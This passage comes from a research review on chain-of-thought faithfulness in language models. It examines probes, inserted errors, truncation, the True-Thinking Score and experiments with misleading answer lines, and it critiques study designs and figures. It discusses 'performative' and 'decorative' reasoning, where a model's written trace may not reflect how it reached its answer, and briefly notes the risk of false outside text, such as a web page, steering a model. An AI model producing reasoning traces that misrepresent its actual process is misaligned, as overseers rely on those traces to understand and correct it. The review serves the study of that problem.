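A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. In Dalton's experiments, linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted the digits of a sum no better than guessing the most common digit, although the model could answer similar problems immediately. The probes were trained on fewer than 200 problems, so they may have missed a signal. The model could also have computed the digits after the prompt ended, while writing the answer. So the model may not need a trace to produce an answer, even if a probe can't find that answer at the end of the prompt.

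A probe that succeeds inside a trace may only be detecting what the model is about to write. Kudo and colleagues' probes began to succeed a few tokens before the trace stated each value. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the next word from the final answer using synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before a trace first named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate with 97% accuracy. At the same token, a probe for the final answer was 22% accurate, where chance was 19%.

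This explanation doesn't cover every successful probe. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that combined activations from all the text so far. The probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next option the trace would mention, and it did well even before the trace had mentioned any option. The two experiments used different tasks, models and kinds of probe, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

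### Probes, forced answers and a reader of the text

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways to predict a model's final answer partway through its trace: a probe, a forced answer and a second model that read the text so far. They told the second model not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" until the text leaned towards an option. Their probe used a weighted combination of activations from many tokens. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, this probe was right 88% of the time on average over the whole trace. A linear probe on single tokens was right only 32% of the time, barely more than the 28% for a probe trained on random labels.

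Like the forced answers, the probe was accurate from the start on MMLU, but on GPQA its accuracy began low and improved gradually. The reader was far less accurate than the other two at first on MMLU and caught up later, while on GPQA its accuracy stayed closer to theirs. The researchers measured how much the rates of improvement differed between the probe and the reader. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS 120B, the contrast between benchmarks was smaller, with a difference of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

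Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model already seems confident of an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. The gap between probe and reader is better evidence of when the text reveals the answer than of whether the model uses the text. As with a flat confidence curve, the later text can still matter. In one MMLU question about Python, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90%, but the trace then noted a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to C.

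Such reversals seem to be uncommon on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's traces once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This reduced token use by 68% on MMLU while keeping 97% of the original accuracy, and by 33% on GPQA with no loss of accuracy.

Difficulty also depends on the model. The probe's average accuracy on MMLU was 55% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion and 88% for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The larger models could probably answer more of the questions without reasoning, although DeepSeek-R1 was also trained differently. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU, so some of the difference between MMLU and GPQA may come from the probes carrying over poorly to GPQA. Forced answers need no training, though, and they showed the same difference between the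 benchmarks.

How well probes predict success before the trace may depend on how much the model reasons as well as on how hard the question is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that probes before the trace predicted GPT-OSS's success rate on a question less accurately at higher reasoning settings. Longer reasoning may make success depend more on what happens in the trace, or it may raise the success rate on so many questions that little variation remains to predict.

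## Inserting an error and letting the model continue

A probe can find an answer in a model's activations, but it can't show whether the model would have followed a trace with different content. Inserting an error into the trace and letting the model continue tests this more directly. Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 along with three others, and many later experiments adapt one of the four.

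### The original four tests

Lanham and colleagues wanted to rule out three ways a trace could mislead its reader. The model might have settled on its answer before writing the trace, which they tested by cutting traces short and by adding mistakes. The trace might help only by giving the model more tokens for computation that the text doesn't reveal, so they replaced traces with rows of dots. Or the wording might encode information that people can't read, so they had another model paraphrase the beginning of the trace.

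The tests covered eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 traces per question and about four sentences per trace. A second model created each mistake by rewriting one sentence, and the researchers found at least 80% of the resulting errors plausible. They plotted the share of answers that stayed the same against the position of the cut or the mistake. The area above that curve is roughly the average share of answers that changed.

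| Task | Area for cuts | Area for mistakes | Accuracy gained by writing a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
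| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on every task, perhaps because a cut only removes support for an answer while a mistake can also lead to a different one. Chance may explain some of the gap, because the model sampled each continuation at random and the figures don't subtract the answers that would have changed without a mistake. How often mistakes changed answers had little to do with how much traces improved accuracy. On HellaSwag, traces made the model less accurate, but mistakes changed more answers there than on five tasks where traces helped.

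Replacing the trace with dots didn't raise accuracy on any task, so extra tokens alone don't explain why traces help this model. The model could still do hidden computation while processing ordinary sentences, since it may never have learned to use a row of dots. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this edit to test whether the model needs the trace's content. It replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes.

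Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit of a trace probably doesn't come from a code in its wording. But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, and the paraphrases that Resck and colleagues used did change some answers.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by counting how often a model's answer with a trace differed from its answer without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models changed fewer answers, and models of each size changed fewer on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues conclude that a model relies less on its trace when a task is easier for it. However, accuracy confounds such comparisons because two correct answers to the same question always match, a problem suggested by the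 title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024).

### Three outcomes of an injected error

Lanham and colleagues recorded whether the answer changed. Jia and Mu also examined how the model dealt with the error. They used 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three steps, drawn from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They corrupted one step located a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

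On GSM8K, the edit changed a number or an arithmetic operator. On the other two datasets, it reversed a conclusion or added a confident wrong answer, a rejection of the right answer, a misleading analogy or a denial of a factual premise. The edits produced 21,238 continuations. Keyword rules sorted them into three outcomes, and a second model, Claude Haiku, classified the cases the rules left unclear.

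Suppose a shopper with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the edit changes the 3 to 7 in the reasoning trace. In a silent bypass, the model continues with 8 apples. In an explicit correction, it writes that the 7 is wrong. In error propagation, it continues with 12 and gets the wrong answer.

| Dataset | Error propagation | Explicit correction | Silent bypass | Accuracy before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
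| GSM8K | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| BBH | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% | 57.9% |
| All three | 27.8% | 26.9% | 45.3% | |

The 27% for explicit correction is almost certainly too high. Two people independently relabelled 500 of the continuations, and they classed 86 of the 119 published corrections as silent bypasses. Under the judge's instructions, a continuation counted as a correction if it used the right value, even if it didn't mention the error. When Jia and Mu tried four versions of the instructions on the recovered answers, the share of silent bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%.

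Error propagation is easier to measure because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong, but the software misread some correct answers on BBH as wrong. In a random sample of 25 BBH continuations, the annotators found 6 wrong answers where the software had found 11. A rate of 6 in 25 is still higher than the rate on MMLU (4 of 27) or GSM8K (0 of 8), but these samples are very small.

### Difficulty and the kind of error

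The best evidence that difficulty affects error propagation comes from within MMLU, where every subject has the same format and received the same kinds of edit. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, and it tended to rise as accuracy fell. Gemma's accuracy was 93% in high-school psychology and 36% in college mathematics, where 52.2% of the errors propagated. Some of this rise may reflect guessing, because Jia and Mu kept only correct answers, and on a hard subject more of those are lucky guesses that almost any disturbance could change. A control with a harmless rewording at the same point would show how large this effect is.

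To separate difficulty from the kind of error, Jia and Mu also put verbal errors into GSM8K traces and numerical errors into traces for BBH's multistep arithmetic problems. These are the rates of error propagation:

| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

A regression on 28,584 continuations attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to problem difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. The second figure is misleadingly low because the regression treated multistep arithmetic as a separate level of difficulty and included only numerical errors at that level. It therefore could not compare numerical and verbal errors on those problems, where numerical errors spread more than three times as often.

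Errors inserted early also spread more often, in 33.5% of continuations at the first position and 22.5% at the last. One reason is that more steps can build on an early error.

### Do models just ignore odd text?

Some of these edits are ones no model would write on its own, so a silent bypass might only show that the model disregards strange sentences. Jia and Mu measured what share of the words that were in the corrupted step but not in the original the model reused. The share was higher when the error spread than when the model bypassed it (38% against 27% on GSM8K, 3.8% against 1.9% on MMLU, and 1.7% against 0.8% on BBH).

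This shows that models sometimes take up the injected content, but it is weak evidence about the bypasses. If an edit names a wrong answer and the model chooses it, the continuation will probably repeat some of the edit's words for that reason alone. On GSM8K, the models also reused over a quarter of the new words in cases counted as ignoring the edit.

Varying the size of the error is a better test of whether Gemma bypassed errors because they looked absurd. If it did, it should have followed small errors more often, but size made little difference. Adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer in 6.1% of GSM8K continuations, doubling it in 5.9%, and doubling it and adding 3 in 8.6%. On multistep arithmetic, the rates were 68.1%, 66.4% and 64.5%. However, even a number that is off by one can contradict the question, which the model can still read, so small errors aren't necessarily hard to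 notice.

When the experimenters added a confidently stated wrong answer or another verbal error to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GSM8K traces, the model instead wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the edit as the end of the solution. Jia and Mu exclude these results from their main comparison.

### What a recovered answer shows

A model can still reach the right answer after the edit because it noticed the error and corrected it. If it objects that the problem says 3 and not 7, it must have read the false step, which prompted the objection. In instrumental-variable terms, the edit failed to change the content of the later working. The unchanged answer therefore tells us very little about whether the answer depends on that working, although Jia and Mu argue that it shows the trace did not causally determine the answer.

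Silent bypasses have a similar problem. If the model writes that the shopper has 8 apples and then calculates their price, it has put the original number back into the trace, and the final answer may depend entirely on that number. The model may also have used the original step in the ordinary run but have another way to reach the answer when that step is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $u$ be the probability that the answer changes if the error stays in the working, and $d$ the probability that the model repairs the error first. If repaired errors never change the answer, the share of changed answers is

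$$u(1-d).$$

With $u=0.9$, a model that repairs 10% of errors would change 81% of its answers, and one that repairs 90% would change only 9%. Both depend on their working to the same degree, but the second is better at checking it.

Jia and Mu's three outcomes can't be used to estimate $u$, because a continuation counts as error propagation only if its final answer is wrong. If the model partly followed the error but reached the right answer through a second mistake, their judge counted this as a silent bypass. Estimating $u$ would require separately counting the continuations whose working adopted the error, whatever the final answer.

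It is also hard to tell from the text whether a silent recovery involved noticing the error. In one BBH trace, the edit claimed that "not(True)" is true, and the model then used the correct value without comment. It may have rejected the claim or never taken it into account. Jia and Mu trained probes to recognise bypasses from the activations, but on human-labelled continuations their probe was right only 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "bypass".

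Models differ in how they check for errors, which makes them harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was less accurate than Gemma on all three datasets, but its errors spread less often on MMLU (2.7% against 22.3%) and BBH (16.8% against 40.9%), the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty were the main factor. Llama was also less accurate than Gemma, and its errors spread more often, at 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH.

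Jia and Mu attribute the distilled model's low rates to a habit of checking that comes from reinforcement learning, although this model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. The model may instead have taken the right answer from its long thinking text, since Jia and Mu edited only the steps it wrote afterward.

The recovery rate is a better measure of the risk that false text from an outside source, such as a web page or another model, will lead a model to a wrong answer. For this risk, it matters less whether the model recovers by checking the text or by ignoring it.

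### Scoring explicit and silent corrections

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) treats explicit and silent corrections differently. Its benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The experimenters placed this argument at the start of the trace and let the model continue. They compared the output with an ordinary run and used only cases where the inserted argument favoured a different answer from the model's own reasoning.

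An output is consistent if each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or explicitly says what was wrong with the earlier part. The inserted argument has causal influence if the model's reasoning or its answer ends up different from the ordinary run. With $o$ for the ordinary output, $o'$ for the output after the insertion, $\chi$ for consistency and $\kappa$ for causal influence, each equal to 1 or 0, the score is

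$$\mathrm{RF}=\chi(o)\,\chi(o')\,\kappa(o,o').$$

The table applies this formula to four possible responses, assuming that the ordinary output was consistent.

| Response to the flawed argument | Consistent | Causal influence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it to the wrong answer | yes | yes | 1 |
| Points out the flaw and returns to the original answer | yes | no | 0 |
| Returns to the original answer without comment | no | no | 0 |
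| Reasons towards the wrong answer, then gives the original one without comment | no | yes | 0 |

A correction passes the consistency test if it is explicit but not if it is silent, which is a useful distinction for anyone who reads traces. But either kind scores 0 if the model returns to its original reasoning and answer. This seems to conflict with the paper's examples of faithful responses, which include a self-correction. Under the formula, a correction can count as faithful only if the model ends up with something other than its original reasoning and answer, for instance because its original answer was also wrong.

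Han and colleagues found that 49.7% of outputs from twelve open models were unfaithful by this standard, mostly because they became inconsistent after the insertion. Faithfulness scores averaged 24% on code and 28% on mathematics, compared with 70% on legal questions. The researchers suggest that a local error in mathematics or code forces the model to change its reasoning, often with no mention of the change, while a legal question allows several defensible arguments.

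Han and colleagues attribute 75% of Magistral-Small's failures and 69% of MiMo-RL's to missing causal influence. An output without causal influence can be consistent only if the model pointed out the flaw, because the inserted argument always favoured a different answer. In some of these failures, the model may therefore have read the argument and openly rejected it.

The score also fell when developers added reinforcement learning to supervised training, from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues point out that such training rewards the final answer and its format but not coherent reasoning. But a model that learned to recover from errors would also score lower, even if it depended on its reasoning as much as before.

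The result depends on whether the model treats the inserted text as its own. Commercial models often don't let users edit their reasoning, so Han and colleagues gave the flawed argument to two of them as an earlier reply and asked them to continue. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-5.1 scored 13%. GPT-5.1 often criticised the argument as if it were the user's, so Han and colleagues excluded these results from their main comparison.

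### The True-Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* proposes a score for single steps that is designed to detect whether a model uses a step, even when the earlier working is enough to reach the answer. In a post about the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe two ways a step can matter. In an "and" relation, the answer needs both the step and the earlier working, so corrupting the step alone changes the answer. In an "or" relation, either is enough, as when a model checks a result it already has, so corrupting the check alone doesn't change the answer.

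To score a step, the experimenters cut the trace right after it, append the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full trace. They do this with the step intact and corrupted, first after the original context and then after a corrupted one. The context here means all the earlier steps. Corrupting a step means adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers. Let $p_{cs}$ be the resulting probability, where $c=1$ if the context is intact, $s=1$ if the step is intact, and 0 means corrupted. The True-Thinking Score is

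$$\mathrm{TTS}=\tfrac12\big(|p_{11}-p_{10}|+|p_{01}-p_{00}|\big).$$

The first difference measures whether the step is needed when its context is intact. The second measures whether the step can support the answer when its context is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has found 7.2% for the television question and then checks the multiplication. With the earlier working intact, corrupting the check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.97 to 0.95. With the earlier working corrupted, the probability is 0.60 after the correct check and 0.10 after the corrupted one. The score is

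$$\tfrac12(0.02+0.50)=0.26.$$

A test using only the intact context would have found an effect of 0.02 and missed the check's role as a backup.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is close to zero. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share of steps that scored 0.005 or less was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were calculations. Steps written by a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. In an earlier version of the study, 12% of this model's self-checking steps scored below 0.005.

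A step that serves only as a backup has a first difference of zero, so its average score can't exceed 0.5 even if it fully determines the answer once the context is wrong. The same limit applies to a step that matters only when its context is intact. Scores above 0.7, which 2.3% of steps reached on AIME, require large effects in both conditions.

Two further experiments suggest that the score measures something real. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asked for the answer again, accuracy held up fairly well. It dropped quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps first. This shows that the model can answer from a finished trace without the low-scoring steps, but it may still have needed them to write later steps.

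In the other experiment, they steered models along the difference between average activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They tested this on cases where a model's self-check was correct but the model had ignored it in favour of earlier, corrupted working. Steering at the best layer switched the model to the right answer in about 51% of these cases. General disruption would be unlikely to correct so many answers.

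The second difference makes the text less natural. The experimenters change each number in the earlier working independently, so the equations no longer balance and the steps contradict each other and the question. Exponents change too, and one example turns $\sin^2x$ into $\sin^{-1}x$. A model would almost never write such a text, and it might respond by abandoning the trace and solving the problem from the unaltered question. The step would then get a low score even if the model normally used it.

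Another problem is that the experimenters deleted steps that contained no numbers, so the scores for those steps reflect a different edit from the scores for calculations. For commonsense questions, they had GPT-5 rewrite the steps instead, which kept the text more natural.

Forcing an immediate answer also puts early steps at a disadvantage, because the model has no chance to build on them. A sentence that defines a variable may shape everything that follows, but if the model can't yet solve the problem, the probability of the final answer will be near zero whether or not the sentence is intact. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. A low score for an early step is therefore weak evidence that the step was decorative.

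## Corrupted steps and the line that states the answer

A test that demands an immediate answer can make early steps look unimportant. A fixed-trace test can instead make late steps look too important, because many worked solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the end of such a solution changes both the last calculations and the stated answer. If accuracy then falls, the model may have needed the calculations, or it may have copied the wrong number.

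Garcia tried to separate these explanations with the solutions that come with the GSM8K problems. Each solution was at least four steps long. Garcia divided it into a beginning, a middle and an end, and corrupted every step in one part by swapping arithmetic operators, adding 1 to numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". The model then read the whole solution and gave an answer. In a second version, a filler sentence took the place of the answer line. These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5-3B:

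| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| Beginning | 98% | 94% |
| Middle | 97% | 90% |
| End | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the end of the reasoning trace lowered accuracy by 76 points when the trace included the answer line and by 4 points when it didn't. Without the line, corrupting the middle had the largest effect, a drop of 6 points. Garcia describes this as a matched comparison on 300 problems, and although the accuracies reported for the original format come from a set of 100, the difference is much too large for that mismatch to matter.

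The test clearly fails the exclusion condition. It treats the edit as a change to the reasoning at the end of the solution, but most of the edit's effect came through the stated answer. The answer line is part of the trace, so a model that copies it is still using its trace, but the result provides little evidence about whether the model follows the reasoning.

The small losses in the right-hand column don't show that the model didn't use the steps either. The same model got only 6% of the problems right when it had no solution to read. It evidently needed most of the solution but could make up for a corrupted third from the remaining text, for example by redoing the last calculation.

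Replacing the answer line also has side effects. When the filler sentence was about checking the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of its answer on 94 of 100 problems. With a plainer filler, it got 27% right, compared with 61% with the answer line, and corrupting the end then raised its accuracy by 12 points. Garcia therefore relies more on the 76 problems that this model solved in both formats. On these, corrupting the end produced a wrong answer 97% of the time with the answer line and 11% without it. So the 7B model copied a corrupted answer line even on problems where it could get the answer from the steps.

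### Correct reasoning with a wrong answer line

Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line independently, again with Qwen 2.5-3B:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, but how much the reasoning matters depends on whether the line is right. A correct line does have the larger effect, adding 60 points when the reasoning is correct and 93 when it is corrupted. Correct reasoning adds 38 points when the line is wrong but only 5 when it is right, because a model that can read the right answer doesn't need the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, correct reasoning adds 31 points when the line is wrong and 1 when it is right.

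The combination of correct reasoning and a wrong answer line makes a useful test by itself, because the steps are intact and the model has to choose between them and the stated answer. Six models took this test on 100 problems:

| Model | Gave the correct answer | Gave the stated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B before instruction tuning | 9% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct | 41% | 59% |
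| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B-Instruct | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct | 94% | 1% |

Larger models follow the wrong line much less often. The 32-billion-parameter model followed it only once on the 70 problems it couldn't solve from the question alone, so already knowing the answers can't be the only reason for its low rate. But size is not the only factor. With a stronger version of the wrong line, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct got none of 200 problems right, and the newer Qwen3-14B still gave the wrong answer 48% of the time. Garcia's summary exaggerates the decline with size because it compares the stronger version at 7 billion parameters with the milder one at 14 and 32 billion.

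Counting only the answers that match the wrong line can also understate its influence. Phi-4's score fell 46 points, from 85% with a correct line to 39% with a wrong one, but it gave the stated wrong answer in only 30% of cases. In the other incorrect cases, the contradiction seems to have led it to a third answer.

Results from reasoning models are more complicated. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, added a wrong conclusion, either alone or with a plausible argument, to the end of each model's thinking text. The models then either had to answer at once or could write an explanation first. The table shows how often they followed the wrong conclusion on GPQA.

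| Model | Bare, at once | Bare, after explaining | Argued, at once | Argued, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77% | 23% | 39% | 20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 17% | 63% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 12% | 17% | 28% | 21% |

The larger distilled model followed bare statements less often than the smaller one when it had to answer at once, but it followed argued conclusions more often. QwQ-32B, which started from the same base model as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, rarely followed either kind, so training matters as well as size. The chance to explain made the most difference for the smallest model, where the rate of following bare statements fell from 77% to 23%. On a set of factual questions, where there is less to work out, that rate fell only from 98% to 86%.

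A large model may also follow a wrong conclusion if the steps before it support it. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models write a trace from an altered passage, then restored the original passage and asked for the answer. Qwen3-32B gave the trace's outdated answer in 66% of conflicts on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In Garcia's test, the wrong line came right after the correct calculation, and large models probably resisted the line because it contradicted that calculation.

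### Where the wrong answer stands

How much a wrong answer influences the model depends on where it appears. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the last line to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct gave it in 2% of cases instead of 59%. A late position is not enough by itself, because a final sentence without an answer never led a model to the wrong answer in 100 trials.

Li, Shi and Li found a similar effect of order. They gave the same traces and passages to models in three arrangements and measured how often the answer followed the current passage on HotpotQA:

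| Model | Trace in the thinking text, after the passage | Trace in the user's message, after the passage | Trace in the user's message, before the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 14% | 38% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 29% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24% | 71% | 78% |

For Gemma and Qwen, the order made the largest difference. For gpt-oss-20b, whether the trace was in the thinking text mattered more, though the instructions also changed between those two arrangements. Removing the trace would not have revealed these differences, because when trace and passage agreed, removing it lowered each model's accuracy by the same amount, within 5 points, in the first and last arrangements.

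The advantage of the last position may be limited to bare statements. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, inserted wrong advice into the prompts of Qwen3.5-27B, on questions the model otherwise almost never missed. A note that only named an option caused errors in 22% of cases when it came after the options and 11% when it came in the system message before the question. When the note included a false argument, the error rates were 40% after the options and 67% before the question. The notes were outside advice, not part of a reasoning trace, but the results give reason to doubt that later text always has more influence.

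### The question-only control

Resistance to corruption is informative about the trace only if the model needs the trace. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right without a solution to read and 91% with one. If corrupting the solution leaves accuracy at 90%, the model may have ignored the solution in both cases, or it may have used the intact version and relied on its own knowledge when it found errors in the corrupted one. Garcia abandoned an early set of easy arithmetic problems because models could solve so many of them without the solution.

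The question-only control measures accuracy without a solution, $A_\varnothing$, and compares it with accuracy given an intact solution, $A$. The test of corrupted steps can go ahead if

$$A-A_\varnothing>0$$

by a statistically significant margin. Qwen 2.5-3B easily met this requirement on GSM8K, with 97% against 6%. On 60 synthetic problems it did not, with 18% against 8% ($p=0.18$).

Garcia holds that a study that fails this control can't support any claim about positions in the trace. That is too strict when corruption lowers accuracy, as it did on the logic questions in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. The drop shows that the text affected the answer, even if the model could have answered correctly without it. Even in a study that passes the control, resistance to corruption is uninformative on problems the model can solve without the trace. Qwen 2.5-32B, for example, solved 30% of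 the GSM8K problems from the question alone.

Garcia proposes a protocol with three parts:

1. Show that the model does significantly better with the trace than with the question alone.
2. Record where the traces state the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, the middle and the end separately, and report all three results.

If the traces always state the answer in the same place, the experimenter should repeat the test with the answer line replaced and see whether the most sensitive part moves. The stray minus signs suggest that this step needs several fillers. In a check on 500 problems, accuracy was 95% with the original line and 61%, 70% and 75% with three fillers.

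The solutions to the 60 synthetic problems define the relevant quantities at the beginning and don't restate the answer at the end. Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters that passed the question-only control on these problems, got 80% right with the intact solution. Its accuracy fell to 3% when Garcia corrupted the beginning, but only to 72% when the middle was corrupted and 70% when the end was. The beginning contains the numbers needed to calculate the answer, not the answer itself. The result is therefore better evidence that a model reading a solution uses its steps when there is no answer line to copy, although Garcia counts it as further evidence that sensitivity follows the location of the answer text.

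### Reading a solution and writing one

These tests concern how a model reads a finished solution. Garcia's forced answers, which showed a small model developing its answer while writing, also show that models can rarely give the right answer early. After the first step, Qwen 2.5-3B could correctly answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and Qwen 2.5-7B only 4.1%. The smaller model's accuracy was 14% after two steps and 27% after three, the latter about half its final accuracy.

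The same small model then read 147 of its own correct solutions with a wrong answer line added. It gave that wrong answer 69% of the time, close to the 63% with the dataset's solutions. A corruption test on the finished text could therefore suggest that the steps hardly mattered, although the model had needed to write them to find the answer.

The figure of under 5% covers only the first step, so a model could still settle on its answer halfway through and write the rest as justification.

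The confound mainly affects fixed-trace tests, in which the model reads a finished trace instead of writing the rest of it. Garcia presents the GSM8K result as a re-examination of Lanham and colleagues' method, but when Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake, they had the model regenerate the rest of the trace, so the original answer line was no longer there to copy.

### Removing the answer line on other benchmarks

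Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, report results that seem to contradict Garcia's. They removed every sentence that declared an answer (3% to 11% of the words) from finished traces, then gave the traces to models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Accuracy did not change measurably on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On LogiQA it fell by about half a point. When they instead cut text from the end of the trace, accuracy declined smoothly as the cuts got longer, with no sudden drop when the conclusion was removed.

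Differences between the edits explain much of the contradiction. Removing a correct answer line tests whether the model needs the line, while corrupting it tests whether a false line can override the rest of the trace. Garcia's 3-billion-parameter model also lost only one point when the line was missing. Wang and Wei's closest test to a false answer line replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one. The models chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time, but much of the surrounding argument would still have supported the correct one.

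However, removing the line that states the answer reduced accuracy in some of Garcia's other experiments. Qwen 2.5-7B lost more than half its accuracy on GSM8K. On 150 commonsense questions with short written answers, deleting the last step, which stated the answer, cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 82% to 35%. Corrupting the step before it had no effect.

The format of the questions probably explains part of this. A trace for a multiple-choice question usually discusses the options, so a reader can often infer the answer without a final statement of it. In the MMLU-Pro test, the traces raised accuracy from 58% to 84%, and the gain remained after that statement was removed. Short open-ended answers seem to fall in between. On two sets of such questions, Li, Shi and Li found that removing the last line of the trace lowered two Qwen3 models' scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points, while the last line alone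 came within 2 points of the whole trace.

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the task matters. Weaker models read growing portions of a stronger model's trace and answered immediately. On AIME problems, 94.5% of the readers' first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came before that point, though the readers may have known or guessed many of these answers without the trace. When the readers could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of first correct answers on AIME came before the trace stated the answer. Readers therefore depended most on a stated answer when the problem needed a long calculation that they had no chance to do.

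The studies also used different models. The answer line had little influence on the largest model that Garcia tested, and Wang and Wei used only newer models, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement is due to format. Adding false declarations to the same models' traces on MMLU-Pro would help to clarify this.

### Is there a point after which steps matter less?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reach a different conclusion about position. They report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the trace, after which further steps have little effect on the answer or even a harmful one. To find it, they corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer shrank. If $M$ is that lead, measured on the model's raw scores and rescaled so that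 models are comparable, the loss is

$$\frac{M_{\text{intact}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{|M_{\text{intact}}|}\times 100\%.$$

The horizon is the step with the largest average loss, leaving out the first step. Ye and colleagues located it for three models on GSM8K, PrOntoQA and a bracket-matching task:

| Task | Steps in the trace | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
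| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons lie between 70% and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps that could matter less.

The design may also create a late peak. The experimenters deleted the text after the corrupted step, so that step was always the last thing the model read, and a wrong answer had the most influence in that position in Garcia's experiments. A late step in an arithmetic solution often contains the final result, so corrupting it is much like writing a wrong answer line. Once the correct result has appeared in the trace, an error in a later step may do little harm because the model can still read the result above it. On GSM8K, the horizon might therefore mark where the answer first appears.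 Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss can mean either that the model relied little on a step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

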